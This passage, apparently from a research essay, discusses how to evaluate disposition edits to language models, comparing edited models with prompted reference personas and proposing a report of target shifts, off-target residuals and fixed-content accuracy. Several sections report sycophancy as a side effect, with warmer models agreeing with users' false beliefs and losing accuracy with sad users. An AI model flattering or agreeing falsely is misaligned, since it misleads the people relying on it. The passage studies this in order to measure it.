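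Locality tests can still be useful for checking that a disposition edit leaves a model's factual claims unchanged. Suppose a model is edited to be more cautious, and a user asks it whether to open a restaurant. Its recommendation may change, but it should give the same figures as before for the rent, the interest on a loan and the user's savings. If it starts to exaggerate how often restaurants close, the edit has made it less accurate as well as more cautious.

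But a model can also influence a decision by choosing which facts to mention. The cautious model might leave out the brother-in-law's 20 years of experience while getting every remaining detail right. It is hard to say whether this omission is spillover or just how a cautious adviser talks. Some responses may also have no checkable content. If a user asks for an opinion of a poem, a warmer model might call it wonderful, and there is no answer key for checking whether that is false praise.

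Edits to honesty or hallucination are meant to change factual answers, so a metric that requires all factual answers to stay the same would penalize them for correcting mistakes. Content drawdown partly avoids this because it counts only answers that were right before the edit. But a more honest model may also start to admit uncertainty about things it used to guess correctly, and content drawdown would count those changes as losses.

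### Distance to a reference model

The unedited model is a poor standard for a broad trait because it lacks the trait. An evaluator could instead choose a reference model, f_ref, that behaves as the editor wants, and measure the distance

d(f∗, f_ref)

where f∗ is the edited model and a smaller distance is better. Hase and colleagues did something similar for facts when they compared an edited model with a Bayesian model that had drawn the right conclusions.

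To illustrate the difference, suppose every reply is either warm or cold. Half of the original model's replies are warm, compared with 80% of the reference model's. The table gives the KL divergence of four invented edits from each model.

| Share of warm replies after the edit | Distance from the original | Distance from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (nothing changed) | 0 | 0.19 |
| 80% | 0.22 | 0 |
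| 20% | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| 95% | 0.83 | 0.14 |

Only the distance from the reference distinguishes the warmer model from the colder one. By that measure, the edit that reached 80% scores best, the edit that overshot scores somewhat lower, and the edit that made the model colder scores by far the worst.

Real replies contain more than one bit of information, so the evaluator needs to compare whole texts. One option is to sample replies from the reference, feed each one to both models, and compare their next-token distributions at every position, not only the first. Adding up the KL divergences along each reply and averaging over many replies estimates the divergence between the models' distributions over whole replies.

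But two models that are equally kind in different words would still be far apart. Comparing their trait scores instead would penalize differences in wording less. The reference would then also provide an expected shift for every trait, which an evaluator could use in place of the slopes.

### A prompted persona as the reference

The easiest reference to obtain is the original model with a persona in its prompt. Such prompts are already a common starting point for making steering vectors. For example, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, computing each one as the difference between a model's average activations when prompted to show a trait and when prompted to suppress it. They then add the same vector at the same strength at every token.

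In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) fed the same replies to a model with and without a steering prompt and measured the difference in activations at each token. A prompt for sycophancy changed the activations a great deal at some tokens and hardly at all at others. A constant vector adds the same shift at every token, so it can point in the same direction as the prompt and still imitate it poorly.

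They therefore trained steering modules that choose a strength for each token. One version of the training minimizes

‖steered activation − prompted activation‖²

averaged over the tokens and layers it covers. This is distance to a reference, but Heyman and Vandeputte use it to make the edit, not to score it, and they measure it inside the model instead of in its output. They can also filter out replies in which the prompt failed to produce the trait or the model stopped making sense, which gives a better reference than the raw prompted model. For some traits, they got better results by training the model to produce the prompted replies without requiring its activations to match. An edit can therefore be good without resembling the reference internally, and for evaluation it is probably better to compare outputs.

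Yang and colleagues included two of these modules in their comparison, one that steers at a single layer and one that steers at every layer. The every-layer module had the stronger effect. On the smaller Gemma, it raised expression of the target concept by 1.31 on a two-point scale, compared with 0.96 for prompting. But it lowered the relevance of replies to the user's request by 0.48, also on a two-point scale, compared with 0.11 for prompting. Yang and colleagues ran this module at a strength of 2, which may have made its effect much stronger than that of the prompt it was trained to copy. Even so, an editor who wanted the model to behave as if prompted would not want this loss of relevance.

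No activation steering method in their comparison expressed the target more strongly than prompting without also having larger side effects overall. This suggests that a prompted model is a sensible standard, but it is weaker evidence for traits. Blas and colleagues' steering vectors expressed personality traits more strongly than a well-known prompting method in 11 of 14 models. If their result holds, a prompted persona could be too mild a standard, and a successful edit would score worse for expressing the trait more strongly.

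### The reference's own side effects

A prompted persona also has side effects, and they count as correct behaviour when an edit is scored by its distance to that persona. When Ibrahim and colleagues used a system prompt to make two models warmer, errors rose by up to 14 points on questions where the user stated a false belief, though the effect was less consistent than with fine-tuning. An edit that exactly reproduced the prompted behaviour, including these errors, would have a distance of zero, while an edit that made the models warm and kept them accurate would get a worse score.

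The same problem takes a different form with Shah and colleagues' agreeable Llama personas, which were mostly less sycophantic than the plain model. If these personas are the reference, an edit that made Llama agreeable with no side effect on its sycophancy would still be some distance from them.

The choice of prompt also matters. Yang and colleagues prompted for the same concepts in two ways, using either a fixed instruction or a short context that a language model wrote for each concept. The fixed instruction reduced the relevance of replies by 0.30, nearly three times as much as the tailored contexts did. An evaluator could account for this by writing several reasonable prompts and measuring how far apart the resulting models are. If an edited model is no further from these prompted models than they are from one another, there is little reason to object to its distance.

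Distance to a prompted persona is most convincing when the editor would be happy with that persona and just wants it without the prompt, which makes it fair to ask why anyone would edit the model at all. There are some practical reasons, such as that a user may be able to talk a prompted model out of its instructions. Where no available model has the intended disposition, such as being very warm and never flattering, there is no reference to measure distance from.

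### What to report about a disposition edit

Until someone finds a better single score, a usable report of a disposition edit would include the edit's declared scope, the target shift, the off-target residuals and the accuracy on fixed content. Such a report might look like this for an invented edit that makes a model warmer, with traits on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
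| Declared scope | Warmer in all conversation. No change to code, calculations or factual claims. No increase in flattery. |
| Target shift | Warmth rises from 0.50 to 0.70 |
| Off-target residual, extraversion | Shift +0.06, slope 0.2, residual +0.02 |
| Off-target residual, sycophancy | Shift +0.12, slope 0 (unwanted), residual +0.12 |
| Fixed-content accuracy, plain questions | 81% before, 80% after |
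| Fixed-content accuracy, sad users | 79% before, 70% after |

The editor has to write the declared scope before seeing the results, as well as put it first in the report. Otherwise, the editor can claim that any unwelcome change was intended. The scope should also settle ambiguous cases that an evaluator would otherwise have to guess at, such as whether a model edited to be warmer should write gentler eviction notices.

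The edit in the table made the model warmer, as intended, and raised its extraversion about as much as expected. The model is almost as accurate as before on plain questions. But it is more sycophantic, and its accuracy drops nine points when users are sad, which is when they are most likely to want a warm reply.

Two such reports are easier to compare if the edits are equally strong. Yang and colleagues plot side effects against the strength of the intended effect instead of testing each method at only one setting, and the same approach would work for traits. A rival edit with a sycophancy residual of only 0.03 is no better than the one in the table if it raised warmth by only 0.05, because both edits then add the same amount of sycophancy per point of warmth.
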